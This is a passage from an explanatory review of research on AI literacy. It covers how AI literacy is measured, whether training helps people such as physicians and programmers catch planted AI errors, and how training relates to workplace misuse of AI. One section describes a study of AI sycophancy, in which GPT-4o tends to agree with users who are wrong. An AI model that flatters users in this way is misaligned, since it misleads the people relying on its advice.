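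## Can AI literacy be measured?

Checking whether certificate holders are AI literate, or whether a course has worked, requires a way to measure AI literacy. Researchers use self-report scales, in which people rate their own AI literacy, or performance tests, which have right and wrong answers. In the few studies that compared the two, people's results were almost unrelated, so the same course can look like a success or a failure depending on the measure.

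### Ratings and right answers

Most older AI literacy instruments are self-report scales. A mid-2024 systematic review found 16 scales, only three of which tested performance, according to Verí's *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026). Researchers have published several more performance tests since then.

*MAILS* (Carolus et al., 2023) introduced the Meta AI Literacy Scale, a leading self-report scale. Carolus and colleagues wrote 72 items and tested them on 300 German-speaking adults. The items cover using, understanding and detecting AI, AI ethics, and people's confidence that they can keep learning about AI. *Sure Enough to Share?* (Xue, Qian et al., 2026), a study of AI-generated video, reused three of the items, including "I can distinguish devices that use AI from devices that do not."

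Carolus also worked on one of the main performance tests, the AI Competency Objective Scale (AICOS). *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy* (Markus, Carolus and Wienrich, 2025) describes how the team collected 282 quiz questions from earlier tests and from online courses such as *Elements of AI*, cut them to 107, and tried those on 514 adults in Germany. The finished test has 51 multiple-choice questions. One reason they gave for building it was Article 4, which at the time still required a sufficient level of literacy.

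Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *How to Assess AI Literacy*, wrote self-report and test questions about the same broad skills and gave them to 288 Taiwanese teachers. For the skill of using AI, one self-report item was "I am skilled in using AI applications to help me complete daily tasks." In one test question, teachers had to choose which of four classroom tasks about a video game called for a high "temperature", a setting that makes a chatbot's output more varied. The right answer was brainstorming new character designs. The other tasks, such as writing a detailed guide to the game's maps, need accuracy more than variety.

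Such tests mostly measure knowledge, although researchers call them performance-based. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) separates them from the much smaller number of studies that score people while they work with AI. The electricity clerk could answer the temperature question correctly and still miss a wrong meter reading.

A measure is reliable if it gives consistent results. The usual statistic, Cronbach's alpha, measures how closely people's answers to different items agree and has a maximum of 1. AICOS scores 0.83 and its 12-question short form 0.71. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the teachers' self-ratings scored 0.89 and the test 0.85, so self-report is at least as reliable by this standard.

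But a high alpha doesn't show that a scale measures the right thing. The three items that Xue and colleagues borrowed cover recognising AI in applications, devices and conversation, and have an alpha of 0.89. Someone who feels confident about one will probably feel confident about all three, whether or not they can actually recognise AI.

### How weakly the two agree

A correlation of 1 would mean that self-ratings and test scores rise together perfectly, and 0 that there is no linear relationship between them. Verí collected these figures:

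| Comparison | People | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Meta AI Literacy Scale and a knowledge test for students | 120 | 0.21 |
| Meta AI Literacy Scale and AICOS | 514 | 0.04 |
| Short versions of both | Up to 2,131 | 0.05 |
| AICOS and another knowledge test | 514 | 0.58 |

The last row shows that two knowledge tests agree fairly well with each other, so bad tests are unlikely to explain the weak correlations in the other rows.

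Verí's pooled estimate for the three self-report comparisons is 0.055, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.047 to 0.156. All three come from one research programme and use versions of the same self-report scale. The published significance level for the largest comparison doesn't fit a correlation of 0.05 among 2,131 people, possibly because fewer people took both measures.

Zhang and colleagues provide a separate check, with different instruments in another country. The twelve correlations between parts of their questionnaire and parts of their test ranged from 0.07 to 0.24. Imprecise measurement makes correlations look weaker than they are, but the standard correction would raise even the strongest only to a little over 0.3.

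Self-ratings can be wrong in both directions, which the averages don't show. Zhang and colleagues identified a group of 43 teachers who rated themselves highly but had lower test scores, and another of 59 who rated themselves low but scored near the average. A school that used self-ratings to decide who needed training would excuse the first group and train the second.

It isn't clear whether earlier training makes people's self-ratings more accurate. Of the 186 teachers who had studied AI literacy, 75 belonged to a group that mildly overrated itself, and no such group appeared among the 102 who had not. Yet Zhang and colleagues also conclude that prior learning is associated with fewer extreme mismatches.

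Self-ratings also poorly predicted how well people worked with AI. Among 83 people, scores on GLAT, a 20-question test of generative AI literacy, predicted performance on such work better than self-rated ChatGPT skills did. The French pupils' questionnaire answers also failed to predict how they handled a chatbot.

Asking people about specific habits may work better than asking how skilled they are. Verí describes a 13-item questionnaire about verification, motivation and reflection when using AI, which its developers tested in six studies with 1,341 people. Those with higher scores judged claims more accurately in a fact-checking task with a GPT-based tool. Some questionnaires can therefore be useful, but this one is credible because its scores were checked against performance.

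### A questionnaire that misfired

*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) studied which AI advisers people prefer for everyday dilemmas. Its 121 participants in the US and UK also answered eight background items on AI literacy, on a scale from 1 to 7.

On seven of the eight items, a higher answer earned a higher score. The fifth item stated that the person is *never* alert to privacy and security issues when using AI. Agreement should have meant low literacy, so the researchers reversed the scoring. The reversed item correlated only 0.19 with the sum of the other seven. Fifteen people (12%) chose 6 or 7, apparently admitting that they never think about privacy.

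Some of them may have meant it, but others probably missed the word "never", which is a common problem with negative items. Park and colleagues understandably left the item out of their final score, but it was the only one that could identify someone who agreed with everything. A participant who picks 6 for all eight items without reading them would average 5.5 with the reversed item included. Without it, they would average 6, which would put them in the top band with the study's 25 highest scorers.

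The other items have problems too. One counts frequent use of generative AI as literacy, so someone who pastes confidential files into a chatbot every day scores higher on it than someone who does so monthly. The item with the highest average, 5.97, was about always complying with ethical principles when using AI, which few people would deny even in an anonymous survey. The average would presumably be higher if respondents' employers were reading the answers.

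Eight questions would be a poor basis for deciding who may oversee a credit-scoring system, although they were enough to provide background information in a study on another topic.

### Confidence and accuracy

Calibration is the match between how confident people are and how often they are right. If a clerk is 90% sure of each of 50 meter readings and 45 are correct, the clerk is well calibrated. If only 35 are correct, the clerk is overconfident by 20 percentage points and will probably check too little.

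A person can be well calibrated without being skilled. Someone who guesses on yes-or-no questions, reports 50% confidence every time and is right half the time is perfectly calibrated but useless as a reviewer. A reviewer also needs to be less confident in wrong answers than in right ones, because that difference shows which answers to check.

Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, gave 246 people in the US twenty logic problems from the US law school admission test. Participants had to send ChatGPT at least one prompt per problem. They solved about 13, three more than an earlier group without AI, but overestimated their scores by about four. The pattern was the same in a second study of 452 people, which had its own comparison group without AI and paid participants for accurate self-assessment. Koch (2026),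 in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, argues that people judge their own ability partly by the polished output they produce with AI.

In the first study, people with higher AI literacy were more confident but judged their own performance less accurately. However, participants rated their own AI literacy after doing the problems, and people who think highly of their AI knowledge may simply think highly of their logic too. The study therefore can't show that real knowledge of AI makes anyone overconfident, which weakens it as an argument against AI courses. It is also dated, because participants used a version of GPT-4o from May 2024. A current model would solve more of the problems, leaving less room for people to overestimate their scores.

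Xue and colleagues had 973 American adults each watch 18 short, silent videos, half of them AI-generated, and judge which were which. Before starting, participants expected to get 61.9% right on average, and they got 62.5%. But the least accurate quarter expected 59% and got 45%, while the most accurate quarter expected 64% and got 82%. Luck accounts for some of these gaps, since 18 videos are too few to rank people precisely.

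Participants who rated their own AI literacy higher were better at spotting AI videos, but they also overestimated their ability more. Self-ratings may have tracked performance better here than in the studies Verí pooled because the literacy items covered recognising AI, which is close to what the task required.

People can also misjudge whether they are improving. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025), participants judged news headlines and images with a chatbot's help and then judged new ones alone. According to MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news*, 67 people took part over four weeks. They were 21% more accurate with the chatbot, but by the fourth week their accuracy without it had fallen by 15 percentage points, even though about a quarter felt they were getting better at detecting false news.

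That is only about 17 people, and the study used roughly 50 news items, so the exact size of the decline is uncertain. But a course evaluation that asked participants whether they had improved would have counted those 17 as successes.

### Who gains from working with AI

*The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, by the economists Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024), describes an experiment that shows why calibration matters for results. The researchers asked 732 people to estimate the probability that the person in each of 160 photographs was over 21. For half of the photographs, 493 participants also saw an AI system's estimate. The researchers told them that the AI was more accurate than the average person but less accurate than the best. The other 239 worked without AI throughout.

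From the photographs judged without AI, the researchers calculated each person's ability (the share they got right) and their calibration:

calibration = −|average confidence − share correct|

The best possible value is zero, and overconfidence counts against a person as much as underconfidence. Nearly 80% of people working alone were overconfident, and average confidence exceeded accuracy by 10.6 percentage points.

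The AI's estimates raised accuracy by 6.9 points from 65.5%. Among people of equal ability, those whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained about 1.4 points more. The biggest gains, nearly 10 points, went to people who were bad at the task and knew it. Overconfident people lost more when the AI was right, and underconfident people lost more when it was wrong. Even with the AI's help, 68% of participants did worse than they would have by copying its answers.

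Caplin and colleagues did not assign calibration at random, so the extra 1.4 points may partly reflect some other trait, although controlling for general reasoning ability barely changed the figure. The AI was also more accurate than about 94% of the people working alone, so doubting their own judgment generally helped them. A skilled reviewer with a poor AI system has more to lose by deferring to it.

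The results suggest that courses should have people practise judging their own accuracy as well as the AI's. The clerks could check thirty summaries, write down how sure they are about each one, and then see which they got wrong. Someone who was 95% sure but right 70% of the time would learn that they were overconfident, which they couldn't learn from a slide about hallucination. The exercise needs real examples from the job, because good calibration on faces doesn't guarantee good calibration on meter readings.

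How much such practice would help is less certain. Caplin and colleagues cite earlier studies in which training improved calibration, sometimes in under an hour. But one of those studies found that feedback reduced people's overall bias without making them better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, and a reviewer needs both improvements. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) describes a trial with 704 people in which feedback on their own thinking did not significantly improve their predictions of their scores on a six-question test. On average, people in all five groups underestimated their scores by 0.5 to 0.9 of a question. A course that told everyone to be less confident would have made those people's self-assessments less accurate.

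### The PISA test in 2029

The first large international test of AI literacy will be part of PISA, the OECD's regular study of 15-year-olds, which will include Media and Artificial Intelligence Literacy (MAIL) in 2029. Pupils will work in simulated online environments, including social media and generative AI tools, according to Media and Learning's *PISA 2029 to assess students' Media and AI Literacy*. A simulation lets examiners give every pupil the same wrong chatbot answer, which a live system can't guarantee.

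The OECD has published a first draft of the assessment framework, *Navigating an Evolving Digital World* (Vargas-Madriz, Piacentini and colleagues, 2026). According to the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, reading will be the main subject in 2029 and MAIL will be the "innovative domain". The platform gave September 2026 as the date for the first results from the previous round of tests, held in 2025. A similar delay would put the first MAIL results in 2030.

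The innovative domain changes each round, so MAIL may never be repeated to show whether countries have improved. Test designers also have to settle the tasks long before pupils sit them, so the simulated AI tools could already look dated in 2029. In *A Vision for Media and AI Literacy in the Digital Age*, Piacentini and Vargas-Madriz present the test largely as a response to false information and its effects on civic life. That is a good reason to test teenagers, but it is quite different from testing whether someone can oversee a hiring system.

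PISA also measures countries rather than individuals. If Estonian pupils outscore Californian ones, the cause could be AI lessons, better reading or more practice at home. The results could help a ministry decide whether its curriculum needs attention, but an employer couldn't use them to show that its staff are competent.

### What a law could rely on

Self-report scales can't support a legal requirement to be competent. Their results are nearly unrelated to test scores, and anyone whose job depends on the result can give themselves the highest rating. Employers can still use the scales to plan training under Article 4. Asking staff where they feel unsure is a reasonable start, as long as nobody treats the answers as proof of competence.

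Knowledge tests could support a rule that people must know certain basics, or help a regulator compare courses by testing groups before and after each one. They can't yet support a pass mark for safe work. The short form of AICOS has norms from 2,131 German-speaking adults, with a median score of 8 out of 12. A law could set the pass mark at 8, but Verí found no validated cut-off for the workplace, so nobody knows whether people who score 8 oversee AI better than people who score 6.

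For a duty like Article 26(2), which requires competent overseers for high-risk systems, the best candidate is a test that uses tasks from the job and plants errors among correct outputs. In one US Navy training programme that Verí describes, a realistic work scenario revealed more about applied AI literacy than generic tests did.

An AI literacy test has to measure the person's ability, not the software's. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* points out that AI working alone does well on many of the tasks in existing studies, so a high score may mostly reflect the AI's ability. Tests for people who supervise AI agents, which carry out tasks rather than just answer questions, are even less developed. Verí found no validated test that covers all the relevant skills, such as limiting an agent's permissions and checking its report against what it actually did.

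Short tests are also imprecise. If a clerk catches seven of ten seeded errors, their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. That range is far too wide to decide whether someone keeps their job. With a hundred errors it narrows to about 60% to 80%, but the test takes much longer. If forty clerks face ten errors each, the company can estimate their average to within about five points. A regulator could therefore fairly hold an organisation to its result with much less testing per person than it would need to hold an individual to theirs.

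## Does training make people better at catching AI errors?

Training probably helps a little if people practise on real mistakes, but hardly any studies have compared trained workers with untrained ones. In one trial, physicians with twenty hours of AI literacy training still did markedly worse when an AI gave them wrong advice. Lessons in prompting have changed how an AI answers people but have not made their final decisions more accurate. Programmers caught more hidden faults after seeing their earlier results, though the alertness that follows a visible failure may disappear after a single task that goes well.

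### Distrust and discernment

Suppose an AI system answers 1,000 cases and gets 900 right. Staff review every answer and correct each error they catch.

| Reviewers | Errors caught (of 100) | Right answers overridden (of 900) | Cases right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 900 |
| Before training | 30 | 20 | 910 |
| After training that only raises suspicion | 45 | 110 | 835 |
| After training that sharpens judgement | 50 | 20 | 930 |

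The suspicious reviewers catch 50% more errors than before the course, but the company would have done better with no reviewers at all. Their distrust has grown, so they reject more answers, both right and wrong. Reviewers whose judgement has improved have gained discernment, the ability to tell wrong answers from right ones.

Before training, 60% of overrides were justified. After training, the share falls to 29% among the suspicious reviewers and rises to 71% among those with better judgement. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, reviewing helps only when more than half of the overrides are justified.

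Distrust is still worthwhile if a missed error does more than six times as much harm as a needless override, because the suspicious reviewers catch 15 more errors but make 90 more needless overrides. Cutting off a customer who depends on a dialysis machine is surely that much worse than an unnecessary phone call. But the electricity company can get more caution without a course by ordering its clerks to read certain letters in full. The better reason to pay for training is to help clerks tell the AI's errors from its correct answers, which is harder to achieve with an order.

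A team's results may improve because people recognise bad advice, or just because they follow a mostly reliable adviser more often. Total accuracy can't distinguish between these explanations, as Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. They had 240 people judge used-car prices with an AI that was right 75% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's separate conclusions from the photographs and the specifications. When the two conclusions agreed, these participants followed the AI more, although agreement made it no more likely to be right. When the conclusions conflicted, seeing them had no effect. The extra information made the advice more persuasive without making its errors easier to find, and an AI literacy course could have the same effect.

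### Physicians who had taken the course

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* is the trial that comes closest to testing a professional AI literacy course. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues at the Lahore University of Management Sciences studied 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. That training was more than ten times as long as the short courses that Provimedia and OpenAI offer.

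Between June and August 2025, each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o along with their usual sources. For a randomly chosen half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. According to the trial's registration, reproduced in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, the errors were subtle but clinically significant, and trained doctors should be able to identify them.

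Without knowing who had received which advice, three physicians graded each answer on its list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each diagnosis, and the proposed next steps.

| Result | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic accuracy | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

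The preprint gives a 95% confidence interval of 8.3 to 19.7 points for the main gap, so chance is a poor explanation. The effect on physicians who read a wrong recommendation was probably larger, because the averages appear to cover all six cases, including the three with sound advice, and only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

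The trial can't show whether AI literacy training works, because everyone in it had taken the training. Untrained physicians might have lost 30 points, in which case the course was valuable, or the same 14. Sánchez (2026) interprets the trial the same way in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review that accepts only peer-reviewed studies as evidence, concluding that training did not prevent the effect in this group, but that the trial neither estimates what training achieves nor shows that it is useless. The result does show that a certificate from such a course is not proof that the holder will catch the AI's mistakes.

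Part of the 14-point gap may also reflect a lack of correct advice rather than misplaced trust in wrong advice. Physicians in the comparison group had correct advice on the same three cases. A physician who spotted a planted error and rejected the recommendation still had to solve the case without that help, and might well have scored lower than a colleague who had it.

Doctors sometimes make the same mistake as an AI without seeing its suggestion. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) describes a study of 13 family doctors in Spain across 260 difficult simulated consultations. An AI assistant produced suggestions in every consultation, but the doctors could see them in only some. When the main suggestion was wrong, doctors who saw it gave a matching diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared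 with 38.8% for doctors who didn't. The difference could be due to chance, and counting every match as over-reliance would have greatly overstated the AI's influence.

An earlier trial by Qazi and colleagues, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, paired access to AI with the same kind of training. LUMS reports that it appeared in *Nature Health*. Of the 58 physicians who finished, those with GPT-4o scored 71.4% and those with only conventional resources scored 42.6%, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points. The researchers concluded that AI education is critical. But all the physicians had again taken the 20-hour course, so the trial measures what GPT-4o adds for trained physicians and doesn't show what the training added.

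Comparison with a third trial, by Goh and colleagues, makes a benefit from training plausible but shows little more than that. In that trial, which Sánchez describes, 50 physicians worked through complex cases, and access to GPT-4 raised the median score only from 74% to 76%. Cusacovich and colleagues mention that the Pakistani physicians may have gained so much more because they had taken a course. But Goh's physicians already scored 74% without AI, so they had far less room to improve than the Pakistani physicians, who started at 43%. The cases and the AI model also differed.

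The earlier Pakistani trial suggests that twenty hours of training did not teach physicians to judge reliably when to overrule GPT-4o. The AI working alone scored 11.5 points higher than the trained physicians who could consult it, so they were leaving good advice unused. Yet physicians did better than the AI in 31% of cases, which Qazi said involved warning signs and context that the AI seemed to have missed. Copying GPT-4o every time would have raised the physicians' average score, and overruling it only in the cases where they did better would have raised it further.

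A follow-up trial improved such physicians' scores by changing what they saw on the screen. Qazi, Ali and colleagues gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations again contained planted errors (*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 2026). Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, plus an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each case. The ratings came from three AI models from different families. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

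Both groups had the training, so the gain came from the added cues. The cues gave physicians a reason to doubt one answer more than another, which a general course can't do. But AI systems also produce the traffic light, so people could come to over-trust it too.

### Lessons in prompting

Lessons in prompting could reduce errors in another way, by getting better answers in the first place.

*The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026) examines errors that begin with the user. Sycophancy is an AI model's tendency to agree with people even when they are wrong. Sixty adults with little experience of chatbots completed four exercises, two before the training and two after. In each, they ranked items for surviving an imaginary emergency on their own, discussed the ranking with GPT-4o and then submitted a final version.

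All 60 participants watched a short video on AI literacy that warned about sycophancy. A comparison group of 28 then learned five general prompting guidelines. The other 32 learned more about why an AI might agree with them and learned five ways to prevent it, such as leaving their own assumptions out of the prompt, asking for criticism and asking for evidence.

The one clear effect of the targeted lesson was that GPT-4o became less likely to put a user's wrong item at exactly the same rank, with odds about three-quarters lower than in the comparison group. But its advice included users' wrong items as often as before, only at different ranks, and the final rankings were no more accurate. If our clerk told a chatbot that a customer was only complaining about the bill and asked for a reply, a lesson like this might lead to a less flattering draft that still left out the dialysis machine.

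The experiment was small enough to miss a modest gain in accuracy. Both groups had seen the AI literacy video, so the experiment compared two lessons and couldn't measure the video's effect. The group with the targeted lesson also started out with more mirroring on one measure, so some of the fall may have been a return to normal.

In 2023, Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants GPT-4 for a range of tasks, including one chosen because the AI was likely to get it wrong. On that task the consultants did worse with the AI than without it, even those who had received an overview of prompting. Today's models would handle many tasks that GPT-4 got wrong, so the experiment is out of date as a measure of AI. But workers still have to recognise which tasks are beyond the system they are using, and a prompting guide doesn't tell them.

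*Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026) cites that finding as a reason for its experiment with Microsoft Copilot. The researchers work for Microsoft, and the participants were 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap. In the part on individual training, one group received standard instruction in Copilot's features. The other learned to treat it as a "thought partner" and had guided practice in refining prompts over several turns. Everyone then wrote a response to concerns about AI at the company, and a second AI model graded the documents.

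Documents averaged 18.1 out of 20 after partnership training and 17.3 after standard training, a difference that could be chance. More of the partnership group got full marks (77% against 62%), but the researchers chose that comparison after seeing that most documents had reached the top of the scale. 55% of the partnership group handed in nothing, compared with 37% of the standard group, so the partnership documents may have come from unusually keen people. In another task, pairs who had to follow a fixed procedure for using Copilot together wrote worse documents than pairs who used it as they liked, but all the pairs with the procedure worked in the afternoon and all the rest worked in the morning.

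The experiment may help a company that wants better drafts, but none of these outcomes measures whether staff would catch an error in one. The researchers planted no errors in Copilot's output and didn't record whether anyone noticed one. The marking scheme for the individual documents covered understanding, strategy and completeness, with no separate mark for factual accuracy, so a document containing an invented figure could have earned 20 out of 20.

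### Practice with failures

Human-factors researchers have long studied complacency, or checking an automated system less than one should. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* describes both complacency and automation bias largely as matters of attention. Letting people experience a failure might therefore do more than telling them about it.

Bahner and colleagues tested this in 2008 with a simulated industrial process and an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Trainees who had seen the aid fail during training later checked its recommendations more thoroughly than those who had not, though they were still somewhat complacent. The aid was very different from a modern chatbot, but a clerk who uses a chatbot to summarize a letter also has to choose whether to check the original or trust the summary.

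A recent experiment with programmers suggests both the promise and the weakness of this approach. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed six Python tasks with an AI coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, and in two others it had an obvious fault that made the automatic checks fail. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect that broke a requirement but passed every check. The researchers told participants at the start that the checks covered only basic functions.

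After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done. They caught 10 of 36 silent defects (28%) before that feedback and 18 of 35 (51%) afterwards, a large improvement for very little teaching. However, everyone got the feedback, so some of the gain may have come from getting used to the tool. The catch rates also don't show whether programmers got better at telling faulty code from correct code or just became more suspicious of all code.

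Programmers seemed much better at catching silent defects right after an obvious failure. They caught 12 of 24 when the defect came directly after a task with an obvious fault, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those eleven tasks came from only six people, so the true drop could be much smaller. Across all the tasks, programmers also did about as well before an obvious failure as after one. But if alertness does fade this fast, a morning of seeing failures in training won't protect anyone for a year.

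Ordinary work makes the problem worse. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* notes that complacency is more likely when a system is highly reliable. A clerk whose AI summaries are wrong one time in ten is regularly reminded to check them. With a better model that errs one time in a thousand, the clerk might go weeks without seeing a mistake, and each good summary makes checking seem more like a waste of time.

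Checking also takes longer. Programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on silent-defect tasks when they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it. Those who missed one mostly felt sure of their work, and tests of AI literacy show similar overconfidence. Even an excellent course is probably a waste of money if the employer then sets targets that allow six minutes per task.

### Teaching where a system goes wrong

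A warning that AI makes mistakes applies equally to every answer, so it can easily produce distrust. A warning that this system often misreads handwritten letters tells people where to look. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, set out two measures of whether such a pattern is worth teaching:

- coverage = errors that fit the pattern ÷ all errors
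- error ratio = wrong answers that fit the pattern ÷ right answers that fit it

Suppose an AI summarizes 1,000 letters and gets 100 summaries wrong. If 150 of the letters are handwritten and 50 of their summaries are wrong, the pattern "handwritten letters" has a coverage of 50% and an error ratio of 0.5 (50 wrong summaries to 100 correct ones). A clerk who rereads only the handwritten letters can find half the errors by reading 15% of the letters. A pattern such as "long letters" might cover more errors, but also so many correct summaries that the clerk learns little from it.

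In earlier work by Mozannar and colleagues, teaching people a system's weaknesses had improved their accuracy at classifying images with AI help, but not at answering exam questions with a language model. Stringham and colleagues suspected that accuracy was the wrong outcome to measure. Someone may realise that the AI is likely to be wrong and still not know the right answer, as happened to the Estonian pupils with their logic puzzles.

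In one study, 20 people decided, for each of 20 questions, whether they would use the AI. They then learned about its strengths and weaknesses and answered the same questions again. Eighteen of the 20 became better at predicting when the AI would succeed or fail. People without a graduate background in computer science improved by about 20 percentage points, and those with one by about 11.

This is one of the few results that point directly to discernment, but the evidence is weak. The study had no untaught group, used the same questions both times, and drew its participants from doctoral students and their friends. Some of the lessons also backfired. Success at anticipating the AI's failures rose from 60% to 92% in elementary mathematics but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios, apparently because people applied descriptions to questions the descriptions didn't fit.

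There may be fewer error patterns to teach as models improve. On a set of 4,900 school mathematics problems, Stringham and colleagues looked for types of problem that a model got wrong at least a third of the time. GPT-3.5-turbo had five such types, which accounted for 38% of its errors. The newer GPT-4o had one, which accounted for 11%. Once the remaining errors are scattered across many kinds of problem, a list of weak spots covers few of them. Models also change every few months, so an employer would have to find the current error patterns in its own work and keep updating the training, which a general course bought from a vendor is unlikely to do.

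### Knowing the subject

People who know the subject are usually better at resisting wrong advice. In the coding experiment, self-described beginners caught 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The beginner and advanced groups were tiny, but the pattern suggests that familiarity with AI doesn't make up for not knowing how to program.

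Experienced radiologists also catch more AI errors than inexperienced ones, but in one experiment even they misread most mammograms when the suggestion was wrong. Sánchez describes the experiment, by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists classified mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among the least experienced readers and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. Wrong suggestions were far more common than in a real clinic, and no patient was at risk, so the drop in practice may be a different size.

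*AI Knows Best?* (2025) found similar results in less specialised work, where tutors and members of the public made decisions about tutoring. When the AI gave a wrong label without an explanation, tutors were wrong 66% of the time and the public 76%. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found that, among 20 radiology residents, a higher level of training strongly protected against automation bias. That training was in radiology, so the result is not evidence for AI literacy courses.

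Experts can also trust AI too little. The trade magazine Medical Economics reports that people often override algorithms even when they know the algorithm is more accurate, and that highly trained experts, including physicians, do this most. In tasks where AI alone outperformed people, adding a person to check its work made the results worse. An experienced loan officer may therefore need to learn how often the scoring tool is right, while a new colleague needs to learn when it is wrong. Giving both the same training on AI errors would at best help the new colleague, and could make the experienced officer's decisions worse.

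Some evidence suggests that skill with AI matters separately. *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026) reports usage data in which 86% of the failures in the least fluent users' conversations were invisible, compared with 22% for the most fluent users, who pushed back more and refined their requests. But the fluent users also had more failures overall. The data can't show whether fluency made them notice more or whether careful people become fluent, and nobody had assigned these users to a course.

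The electricity clerk needs little subject knowledge to catch an error, because anyone who opens the letter can read the meter figure. A course for clerks can reasonably concentrate on when to open the letter. In credit scoring or diagnosis, the hard part is recognizing that a plausible answer is wrong, so an employer with a limited training budget may benefit more from teaching staff about credit or medicine than about AI.

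### What kind of training, and for how long?

Attempts to improve how people rely on AI have had mixed results. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance through people's behavior. Interventions helped in seven, hurt in five and had no clear effect in six. The count covers interventions in general, so it is only a rough guide to the effect of courses, and 20 of the experiments used novices. Still, the results give employers reason to think that a sensible-looking lesson could make reliance worse.

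General information alone is the least promising kind of training. It is cheap to provide, and people may need it before they can understand anything else, but the Estonian pupils who read about ChatGPT's mistakes mostly became more distrustful. Prompting lessons seem better suited to getting good answers than to catching bad ones. The French workshop led pupils to question a chatbot more, but it included practice at judging answers, which a list of prompting tips lacks.

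Practice on the employer's own system, with feedback on both missed errors and needless overrides, is the most promising form of training. Bahner and colleagues, Dissanayake and colleagues, and Stringham and colleagues each support a different part of this approach, but none tested all of it on people doing their usual jobs. Adopting it now would be a reasonable bet for a company. The programmers' results suggest that the practice would have to be repeated, which is one argument for planting errors in routine work.

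Almost nothing is known about how long any benefit lasts. Koyuturk and colleagues, Stringham and colleagues, and Farach and colleagues all took their measurements on the day of the training. Farach and colleagues cite research on workplace training in which brief courses often changed attitudes immediately, but the change faded without reinforcement. Texas requires public employees to take a course every year, which presumes that some benefit lasts about twelve months. Nobody appears to have tested whether people who took an AI literacy course catch more errors months later than colleagues who did not.

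## Does training reduce misuse of AI?

An employee who is good at catching an AI's errors can still paste a customer's medical details into a free chatbot. Governments hope AI literacy will also prevent this kind of misuse, but there is very little evidence either way. In one experiment, a 15-minute tutorial made people harder for a chatbot to persuade. The closest large field trial tested phishing training rather than AI training, and the training barely helped. Courts worldwide have dealt with more than 2,300 cases of AI-invented material, but neither the rise in that count nor its recent slowdown shows whether training lawyers works.

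### What a course could prevent

Misuse here means using AI in ways that break rules or cause harm. Human-factors researchers also use the word for relying too heavily on a machine, so a study of "misuse" may be about automation bias instead.

| Misuse | Out of ignorance | Because of incentives or intent |
|---|---|---|
| Putting confidential data into an unapproved tool | A clerk doesn't know that the chatbot's operator may keep the text | The clerk knows, but the approved tool is slow |
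| Passing on unchecked output as fact | A lawyer doesn't know that chatbots invent cases | The lawyer knows, but the brief is due at midnight |
| Hiding the use of AI | A freelancer doesn't know that the client expects to be told | The freelancer fears that the client will pay less |
| Deceiving others with AI | Rare | A fraudster wants money |

A course gives people knowledge, so it can plausibly prevent the cases in the middle column. It does little to prevent misuse caused by deadlines or slow tools, and a good course would probably help a fraudster write better scams.

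Real cases can be hard to sort into ignorance and deliberate misconduct. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes two findings by the office that investigates misconduct by the US Justice Department's own lawyers. One lawyer violated department policy by uploading confidential documents to a public AI platform. The documents included two under a court's protective order and records with employees' medical information. A course might have prevented this if the lawyer didn't understand the risk. The other lawyer filed a brief with invented quotations, then told the court that it was a draft filed by mistake, without mentioning AI. The invented quotations may have come from ignorance, but the office found that the lawyer knowingly violated the duty to be honest with the court.

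A course can also deter misuse if employees learn from it that their employer checks which websites they use. But then the checking mostly deters them, and the employer could announce it just as well in a short email.

### What workers admit to

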